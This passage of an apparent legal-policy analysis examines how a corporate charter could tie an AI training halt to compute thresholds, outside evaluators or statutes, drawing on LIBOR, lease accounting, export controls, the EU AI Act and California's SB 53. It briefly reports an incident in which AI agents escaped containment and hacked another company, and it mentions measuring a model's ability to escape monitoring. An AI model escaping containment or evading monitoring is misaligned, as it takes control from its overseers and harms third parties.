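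The Commission has also rejected whole revisions, including changes to the toddler-bed standard in 2012 and 2015, according to CPSC's *ASTM's Revisions to Safety Standards for Durable Infant or Toddler Products* (2012) and *RCA* (2015). Rejecting a whole revision can discard useful changes. When the Commission refused a revision to the standard for children's folding chairs, its chair, Hoehn-Saric, wrote in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric* that the revision contained a better test for head entrapment, and asked ASTM to send it back without the problematic language. CPSC still uses the general procedure, and adopted a new standard for child gates through it in 2026.

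A charter could copy this design by letting outside updates take effect unless a reviewer finds that they weaken the trigger. Choosing the reviewer is difficult. The Commission does not sell toys, so it gains nothing commercially from a weaker limit, but a developer's board has a commercial stake in the decision to halt. If the board were the reviewer, it could accept every update that loosens the trigger and reject every update that tightens it.

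### Rules that stop matching their purpose

The forklift rule became outdated because the publisher of the standard it relied on updated that standard. Other rules fail because what they measure no longer tracks what lawmakers care about. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* made this point about training compute. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives earlier examples, such as the export limits on supercomputers that the US government had to keep raising.

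The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete in less than six years because it relied on a fixed definition. Congress expected digital audio tape to become common in homes and required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties. The act's definition of a digital musical recording left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from such drives, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the device. The court recognised that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the wording.

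Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its law on driverless cars used a definition so broad that it technically covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one.

People can also design a product to fall just outside a definition. After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. A year later the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the modified chips, and the new rule took effect in less than a week. The department could respond because it controlled the rule. If a developer trained a model that stayed just under its charter's compute threshold, nobody outside the company could tighten the clause, since the developer's board must first adopt a resolution to amend the charter.

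*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, with an instruction to interpret the rule accordingly. In a charter, this might persuade a court to apply "training" to a technique the drafter did not foresee. It would help much less with a numerical threshold, because 9 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26 whatever the clause's purpose. The paper also recommends periodic reviews, though it acknowledges that agencies often treat them as a formality.

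### Charters that follow or freeze outside law

Delaware charters already contain both static and dynamic references. The most common dynamic reference concerns directors' liability. Since 1986, section 102(b)(7) of the General Corporation Law has allowed a charter to protect directors from paying damages for certain breaches of duty, mainly carelessness. Many companies adopted clauses that protect directors to the fullest extent the law permits, as the legislature may amend it.

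In August 2022 the legislature extended section 102(b)(7) to senior officers, though only for claims that stockholders bring directly, not those brought on the corporation's behalf. Charter clauses that named only directors did not expand to include officers, because the words "as amended" updated only how much protection directors received. Companies that wanted to protect officers needed a stockholder vote to amend their charters. Some faced litigation over the vote, until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in January 2024 that Fox and Snap had not needed a separate vote of their non-voting shares.

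The legislature controlled this standard, and corporations had every reason to welcome its change, but the dynamic wording covered only part of that change. All four sample clauses could have the same problem because they prohibit training an "AI model". If an evaluator began testing teams of AI agents and found that a team had a dangerous ability that none of its models had alone, a dynamic evaluator clause would incorporate the new tests but might not apply to the team.

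These liability clauses also lend some support to the legal argument for dynamic references. Section 102(d) excludes liability protection, so the clauses probably rest on section 394, which automatically adopts changes to the corporate statute. Section 394 would not cover changes to an AI statute.

Takeover provisions often use a static reference instead. In the 1980s many companies adopted "fair price" provisions, which require a large stockholder seeking a merger to pay a minimum price or win a larger vote, unless independent directors approve the deal. These provisions commonly identify the stockholder's affiliates using the definition in the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 12b-2 "as in effect on" a stated date. The AIM bylaws used similar federal definitions but did not fix them to a date.

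A static reference protects a charter's bargain from changes made by a regulator with other purposes. In 2022 the Commission proposed to treat holders of some cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares under its rules for disclosing large stakes. It decided in 2023 to issue guidance instead. If it had adopted the proposal, a charter that followed the ownership rule dynamically could have applied its takeover restrictions to more investors, even though the Commission was concerned with disclosure. The idea of corporate control changes slowly, so a static reference avoided that risk with little drawback, but the abilities of AI models change much faster.

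Preferred stock issued by investment funds offers a closer parallel to the dynamic evaluator clause. Closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares, often sell preferred stock with a credit rating. The stock's terms may require the fund to hold enough assets to satisfy the rating agency's guidelines, including any later revisions. The guidelines specify which assets count and how far to discount their market value. If the discounted total falls below the required amount and the fund does not correct this in time, it must redeem some of the preferred stock.

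Here an outsider can tighten a condition and force the issuer to act, much as an evaluator could force a halt. Funds accept this because investors want the rating, and a fund that ignored the guidelines could lose it. But fund terms may also let the board replace one rating agency with another, and a similar power to replace the evaluator would make a halt trigger easy to escape. Many of these funds are Maryland corporations or Massachusetts trusts, so their terms do not establish how much Delaware law would allow.

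### Loan covenants and the change in lease accounting

A loan agreement often limits the borrower's debt to a multiple of its earnings. The parties calculate debt and earnings under generally accepted accounting principles, which a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets for American companies. Lenders and borrowers therefore have to decide what happens when the Board changes its rules.

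In 2016 the Board made a large change to its rules on lease accounting. Under the old rules, a company reported many ordinary leases of shops, aircraft or offices only in the notes to its accounts. The new rules, which public companies began to apply in 2019, require companies to record nearly all leases longer than a year as liabilities on the balance sheet.

A company with $300 million of borrowings and $100 million of annual earnings has a debt-to-earnings ratio of 3.0, within a covenant limit of 3.5. If it also has $80 million of lease obligations, and its loan agreement counts them as debt once they appear on the balance sheet, the ratio rises to 3.8 and the company breaches the covenant although its business has not changed. The Board reduced this risk by classifying liabilities from ordinary operating leases as something other than debt, but the result still depended on how each agreement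 defined debt.

Many agreements avoided the problem with "frozen GAAP" wording, which applies the accounting rules in force on a stated date. Others followed current rules but allowed either side to call for renegotiation after a change, with the old rules applying until the two sides agreed. Some agreements froze only the treatment of leases. The static versions preserved the original bargain but required borrowers to keep a second calculation under rules they no longer used in their published accounts.

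The version with renegotiation worked because the lender did not want a default caused by bookkeeping, the borrower needed the loan, and the old rule bound both of them while they talked. A halt trigger could work the same way, with an evaluator's old test applying until the stockholders approve a new one. But the evaluator would have to keep running the old test, which is harder than redoing a calculation with figures the company already has. The corporation would also be negotiating alone, with no lender to refuse a bad replacement.

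### The end of LIBOR

Unlike the accounting rules, which changed but remained in existence, the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR disappeared. It estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another, using figures submitted by a panel of banks. When Congress legislated on the subject, it put the value of contracts using LIBOR at more than $200 trillion worldwide.

The banks that supplied the figures also held contracts whose value depended on them. Some submitted false figures to help their trading positions, and in 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million in penalties. Banks became reluctant to take part, and in 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that it would stop compelling them to do so after 2021. The panel for dollar LIBOR ended on 30 June 2023.

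The affected contracts included preferred stock that paid a fixed dividend for some years and then a dividend based on LIBOR. Since such terms form part of a Delaware charter, companies had in effect put a dynamic reference into their charters. This reference raised little legal difficulty because a published rate is a specific fact.

Most older terms included a fallback, but it was written for a day when LIBOR was missing, not for its permanent end. The issuer or its agent would first ask several banks for a rate. If too few replied, it would use the last available LIBOR figure. Once LIBOR had ended, banks had little reason to answer, so the last figure would have applied for every later period, turning a floating rate into a fixed one.

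Many lenders and borrowers agreed to replace these terms with ones that named the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans. Bonds were harder to amend because changing the interest rate often required every holder's consent. Changing the terms of preferred stock generally required a vote of its holders.

Congress dealt with the remaining contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. Its effect depended on the fallback:

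| Fallback in the contract | Likely result without the Act | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uncertainty or a lawsuit | A SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve |
| Ask banks for rates, then use the last LIBOR figure | A rate frozen at its last level | The Act disregards both steps and normally supplies the SOFR-based rate |
| A named person chooses a replacement | That person's choice, if they make one | The choice stands, or the SOFR-based rate applies if they miss the deadline |
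| A specific rate unrelated to LIBOR, such as a bank's prime rate | The named rate | The named rate |

The Federal Reserve added a fixed margin to SOFR because LIBOR had usually been higher. For three-month LIBOR, the margin was 0.26161 percentage points, the median difference over five years. The Act also protected people from being sued for choosing the Federal Reserve's replacement. Its definition of a LIBOR contract included organisational documents and shares, so Congress in effect replaced a term in some corporate charters without a stockholder vote.

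The Act did not end every dispute. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust had two series of preferred shares whose dividends were due to change from fixed to floating rates in 2024. In 2023 the trust, which applied the shares' fallback terms itself, announced that the dividends would stay at their fixed rates. The final fallback was the dividend rate for the preceding period, which was the fixed rate because the shares had not yet begun to float. This saved the trust money at the interest rates of the time, but shareholders had expected a floating dividend, and one of them sued.

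The British regulator also required LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some dollar rates under that name until September 2024, using a formula based on SOFR instead of submissions from banks. A contract that referred only to the published name could therefore end up using a rate calculated by a quite different method. An evaluator could similarly keep a test's name after replacing its contents, so a charter needs to identify the method as well as the name.

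The fallback that repeats the last result is the most dangerous of these for a halt trigger. Suppose the evaluator closes after finding that none of the corporation's models has the Capability. If the charter carries that finding forward, the corporation can keep training more powerful models indefinitely. Congress fixed LIBOR contracts because trillions of dollars depended on them and both sides needed some rate to apply. Nobody outside a single AI developer would have the same reason to fix its charter, and the developer might prefer to leave the clause broken. A fixed compute limit that applied until a new evaluator was in place would be safer, because it would give the corporation a reason to find one.

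## Measurements of how quickly a fixed training-compute figure goes out of date

A fixed compute limit, whether it is the halt trigger itself or a fallback for one, covers fewer dangerous models as better training methods lower the compute needed to build them. Researchers have estimated how fast this happens, and in December 2026 Anthropic published information about its own models that helps show what those estimates mean in practice.

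### What a drafter gains from using compute

A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip completes per second and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 25,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform 10^19 operations a second in total, and reach 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A board could compare the estimate with the limit in the compute clause when it approves the budget, and engineers could keep a running count and stop at the limit.

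*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute predicts a model's average error fairly smoothly but does not reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped.

A developer can test a model during training, but a test can only detect an ability the model already has. An evaluator clause can therefore stop training only after a model has become dangerous, whereas a compute clause can prevent the first dangerous model from existing if its figure is right.

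### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, collects several earlier estimates. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu's less certain estimate in 2022 was about nine months. A 2024 analysis of language models estimated a halving time of about eight months, so the same performance needs 2.8 times less compute each year.

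A newer and higher estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests, so they collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them all to one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, so on a benchmark with an α of 2, a year's progress would raise the top score from 50% to about 75%.

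With the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues could estimate how the compute needed for a given capability changed over time. They concluded that it fell about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. For the frontier of algorithmic efficiency, they estimated an improvement of about ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

The table applies these rates to a static compute clause with a limit of 10^26 operations. The last column shows how much compute a developer would have needed on the Adoption Date to match a run of 10^26 operations carried out two years later.

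| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year for results that took 10^26 | After two years | Adoption Date equivalent of a 10^26 run two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** (low end of the 2025 range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| **2.8-fold** (2024 estimate) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| **Sixfold** (2025 central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
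| **Ninefold** (2025 estimate for the efficiency frontier) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
| **Fiftyfold** (high end of the 2025 range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match the original 10^26-operation run with 10^25 operations after about 15 months. After two years, a company that stayed just under its limit could train a model that would have needed 36 times the limit when the stockholders approved the clause. Even at the slower rate estimated in 2024, the model would have needed eight times the limit.

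### Whether one rate applies at every scale

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with one innovation removed at a time and measuring how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. The 2024 analysis had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

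The researchers traced much of the difference to innovations that help more as training runs grow. The main one was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so their conclusions about large systems depend on extrapolation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which an innovation could improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25.

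If many innovations work this way, the table's lowest compute figures are probably too low, because a small run would not get the full benefit of methods that work best in large ones. This is somewhat reassuring about small developers, but much less so about a company with a halt trigger at 10^26, because it can train close to that limit, where these methods save the most compute.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute may have produced much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time, since the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A company that kept every run below 10^26 might therefore improve more slowly than the sixfold estimate implies, so the clause could last longer.

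More recent data point towards faster improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extra compute also lowers loss, so this is not a measure of efficiency. Broader measures of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Still, the faster fall in loss is a reason not to treat sixfold as an upper limit for 2026.

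### What a limit of 10^26 would have stopped in 2026

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, no known model had exceeded 10^26, which was about five times the compute used for GPT-4. By 2026 Anthropic could train much more capable models without reaching 10^26.

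If Anthropic's charter had contained the static compute clause with a 10^26 limit, the clause would not have stopped the training of most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic has not said which, if any, exceeded the limit. Replying to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably did. His earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, put the largest model of 2026, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. If those guesses are right, the clause would have blocked Anthropic's largest models.

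Outsiders' estimates of training compute have been unreliable. Nesov's careful estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure Nesov concluded that several of those models were probably below 10^26, which is on the other side of the limit. Someone with the training records can establish the figure with little room for dispute, but developers usually keep those records secret. Stockholders would have to rely on management's figure unless they had a right to an independent count.

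The disclosure is direct evidence that a fixed limit can miss frontier models, but it does not establish a rate of progress, because Anthropic gave an upper bound for most models rather than a figure for each. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to advance faster as AI takes on more algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs.

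McCandlish also connected the 10^26 figure to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributed this gap to reliance on the compute threshold, according to IT之家. If that is right, a static compute clause with the same figure in OpenAI's charter would not have stopped the company from training the models involved.

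### What counts as training

The words "uses more than 10^26 operations in training" don't specify which operations count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers have no agreed standard for counting training compute. Estimates usually include only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

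Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. Under the narrow definition, the total is 7 × 10^25, and training can continue. Under the broad definition, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer must stop.

The choice of which training stages to count used to matter less. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since come to rely heavily on other stages, including reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. For a distilled model, the drafter must decide whether to count the larger model's training compute too. Excluding it could let a model trained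 with little compute gain abilities that took far more than 10^26 operations to develop, while including it would put even a small model distilled from a large one over the limit.

Kaplan's data show that pretraining alone is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Small gaps may mean little because the evaluation settings differed, but reinforcement learning clearly accounts for some of the improvement.

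These results also weaken the case for an alternative to compute limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A fixed loss figure would have one advantage over a compute figure, since more efficient pretraining would bring a model to the limit sooner. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, with new safety risks. A compute clause that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

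Anthropic's figure apparently uses the broader count. backslashN points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so the frontier Claude models were not below 10^26 merely because Anthropic had left out those stages.

The unit of training compute also needs a definition, because chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast with an 8-bit format as with a 16-bit one. If a company trained in the 8-bit format but estimated its operations by multiplying chip-hours by the 16-bit speed, it would report less than a quarter of the true number. The charter should require a count of operations actually performed and state whether operations in all formats count equally.

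A halt trigger also needs to cover models that a company trains in stages. If each new version starts from the last and the count restarts each time, a company could continue indefinitely with runs of 5 × 10^25 operations without reaching the limit. SB 1047 partly addressed this by treating a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A trigger would be harder to avoid if it counted all the training that contributed to the current version.

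### Improvements that use little or no training compute

Developers can improve a finished model through better prompts, tools or modest fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which many such methods gave gains equivalent to those from a fivefold increase in training compute, and some gave gains equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26.

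A user can also use more compute when running a model, for example by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. A developer can plan for this by training a model with less compute and letting it do more work on each question. A limit on training compute does not count this later compute, or the compute used to run many copies of the model at once, which could make a cyberattack faster or larger. To cover these uses, a charter would need a separate restriction on how the company runs its models.

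### Cheaper hardware and harmless models

Falling hardware costs create the opposite problem by bringing more models over a fixed threshold. Only two models had used more than 10^23 operations by 2017, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 a few years later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising their thresholds.

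A halt trigger binds only one company, so its burden depends on whether that company's ordinary products exceed the limit, not on how many models across the industry do. Most Claude models were still below 10^26 operations in 2026, so for Anthropic, the problem of a fixed limit covering ordinary products had developed more slowly than the problem of it missing capable models.

A model that is cheap to train is not necessarily harmless. If training methods keep improving, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2026. It may be unremarkable beside its competitors and still have the ability that the drafters feared. The clause would be too broad if 10^26 had been too low from the start, if the model had a narrow and safe purpose, or if society had since developed good defences. There would also be less reason to stop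 one company once many others could train an equivalent model, since the danger would exist anyway. CNAS, an American security think tank, once projected that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, which would allow many more developers to reach it.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds generally do not claim that the figure alone identifies dangerous models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to select models for further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results would determine what safeguards the developer needs. It also advises regulators to update the figure and combine it with other measures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes the threshold as a filter that needs a mechanism for updating.

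This defence suits a reporting law, but the static compute clause has no second stage. Once a training run exceeds the figure, the corporation must stop, even if every test suggests the model is safe.

The two uses also call for different figures. A filter should be low because evaluators can clear a harmless model it selects but may never examine a dangerous one it misses. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the regulatory threshold since June 2026, and McCandlish acknowledges that the lower figure could bring more of the company's own models under regulation. The same figure could stop much of the company's ordinary work if it directly triggered a halt. A drafter could instead have the low figure trigger an independent evaluation before training continues, and reserve the halt for a much higher figure or an adverse finding.

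### What the measurements leave out

The estimates of algorithmic progress concern general capability, but a drafter usually cares about a specific ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Ho and colleagues reduce each model to a single number and acknowledge the simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The compute needed for a dangerous ability could therefore fall faster or more slowly than sixfold a year, and these data cannot establish which.

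Some dangerous systems need very little compute. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for specialised systems by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A charter could do the same, but the drafter would need to know in advance which fields required a lower threshold.

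Kaplan instead proposes measuring a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. These measurements are closer to the dangers than compute is. But the company can test capabilities and evasion only once it has a model, so a charter that replaced its compute figure with these measurements would lose most of its advance warning.

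## How governments have changed or repealed their definitions of frontier AI

With a dynamic statute clause, stockholders rely on legislators and regulators to keep the definition of a dangerous model current. The earliest AI definitions such a clause could follow date from October 2023. US export controls on supercomputers offer a longer record, because they used a computing threshold that the government revised many times.

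### Supercomputer export controls

The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, including China and Russia. For many years it measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1997 Congress wrote a figure of 2,000 MTOPS into law, but the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* also allows "such other" level, which let the President change the figure. Before changing it, the President had to report to Congress on whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

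The General Accounting Office (GAO) audited the government for Congress. Its reports *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002) give most of the figures below, which applied to exports to China and Russia.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| **January 1996** | 2,000 MTOPS for possible military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
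| **Before January 2002** | 85,000 MTOPS |
| **January 2002** | 190,000 MTOPS |
| **April 2006** | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new formula |

By GAO's count, presidents revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised the threshold almost a thousandfold.

Presidents justified the increases by arguing that technology was advancing so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon cover ordinary business machines. Industry also pressed for increases, and the one in January 2002 began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Company representatives told officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early that year, and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the threshold stayed the same. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign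 supply because industry "had made its case informally". GAO then contacted the ten companies that the President's report named as producers of these servers and found that only Unisys was making any in May 2002.

The threshold also applied only to single machines, but buyers could link many smaller computers that needed no licence. In 2000 GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build such clusters with a capacity of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure, but the government kept using it for more than five years afterwards.

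The replacement for MTOPS took effect on 24 April 2006. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that MTOPS could overstate scientific computing power by up to a factor of two and did not adequately separate cheap off-the-shelf systems from specialised ones. The new formula counts only high-precision operations. It multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which matter most for national security work, and by 0.3 for other processors.

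A change of unit like this could disable a charter clause. A clause that used "the number of MTOPS that the government sets from time to time" would have referred to nothing after April 2006. The dynamic compute clause would fail in the same way if the Regulator replaced its compute figure with a different measure, such as a capability score. The dynamic statute clause would keep working because it refers to the whole definition rather than only the compute figure.

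Even a regulator that updates its thresholds often can leave one out of date. One export rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a special review. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that it had raised the main threshold several times but "repeatedly overlooked" this figure.

The threshold continued to rise under the new formula. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum, agreed in December 2009 to raise it, and the President reported the change to Congress in February 2011. Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* describes another increase in 2016.

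All these increases let companies export more powerful computers without a licence. That often made sense for export controls, since requiring a licence does little good if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere. Wide availability is a weaker reason to loosen a halt trigger, at least for stockholders who don't want their own company to add to a danger others have already created.

### Executive Order 14110

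President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The other definition was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the "first living example" of a compute threshold. It was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which the department would then have to update regularly.

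For almost 15 months the department had the power to update the definition, but it never did. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but the rule was not final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked many of Biden's orders on taking office, so the revocation is not evidence that 10^26 was the wrong figure.

After the revocation, a dynamic clause tied to the order would have had no current definition to apply. A stockholder could have argued that the last definition still applied. But the words "from time to time" fit a repeal at least as well as an amendment, and a management that wanted to continue training would have made that argument.

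A static clause would have survived, because the text of the order is still public. But a drafter who froze the whole definition would also have kept the instruction that let the Commerce Department replace the placeholder, and so would have accidentally allowed later updates to change the clause.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Using more than 10^25 operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and a model below that threshold can still qualify.

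Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the figure and add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object to an amendment and can extend that period by another three. Similarly, the American toy safety regulator can refuse a new edition of the toy safety standard. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 51(3) by December 2026, so the figure was still 10^25.

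Part of the definition changes in effect without any amendment, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Even a static reference to this text would therefore follow the state of the art. A developer at the frontier would always meet the test, but one that trained an equally dangerous model two years later might not.

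The Commission's power to classify individual models would have a more direct effect on a charter. Suppose a Delaware corporation's statute clause followed the EU definition, and the Commission classified one of its models as having systemic risk. The corporation would then have duties under EU law, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, and its charter would also require it to stop training the model. The Commission's criteria include a model's number of registered users, so a model's popularity could contribute to a halt.

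The drafter would also have to say how the charter treats the Act's presumption that a model exceeding the figure poses systemic risk. The Act lets a developer contest that presumption. Unless the charter says otherwise, the corporation might claim that it can continue training until the Commission has rejected its argument.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations (*California SB 53*, 2025). This total includes computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

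The previous section described a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. If those operations don't count, the total is exactly 10^26, which does not exceed the threshold. The EU's method includes them and gives 1.1 × 10^26. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore classify the same model differently.

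The definition also causes a timing problem for a halt trigger. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model meets it only after training has passed that figure. A charter that used this definition could let the corporation begin a much larger run and then require it to stop partway through. To avoid this, a drafter would also need to borrow SB 53's separate definition of a "frontier developer", which includes a company that has started training a model and intends to exceed the figure.

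SB 53 gives no agency the power to change the definition. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how the Legislature should update it, and the first report is due on 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If the Legislature responded to the first report with an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after the original did.

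An earlier version of the bill would have allowed faster changes by letting the Attorney General adjust the definition. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced that power with the annual report as part of changes that addressed opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports more broadly that technology industry lobbying weakened the law.

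Under SB 53, the department's recommendations should also take account of similar thresholds elsewhere and make the definition apply to "foundation models at the frontier", let companies determine before training whether they are covered, and let outsiders verify the answer. The last two aims would suit a halt trigger well. Limiting the definition to frontier models is less suitable, because a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

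It is hard to predict whether an update would raise or lower the figure. The supercomputer thresholds always rose, and larger training runs could lead California to raise its threshold too. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a definition that covered all frontier models might need a lower figure or a different measure.

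### New York and Illinois

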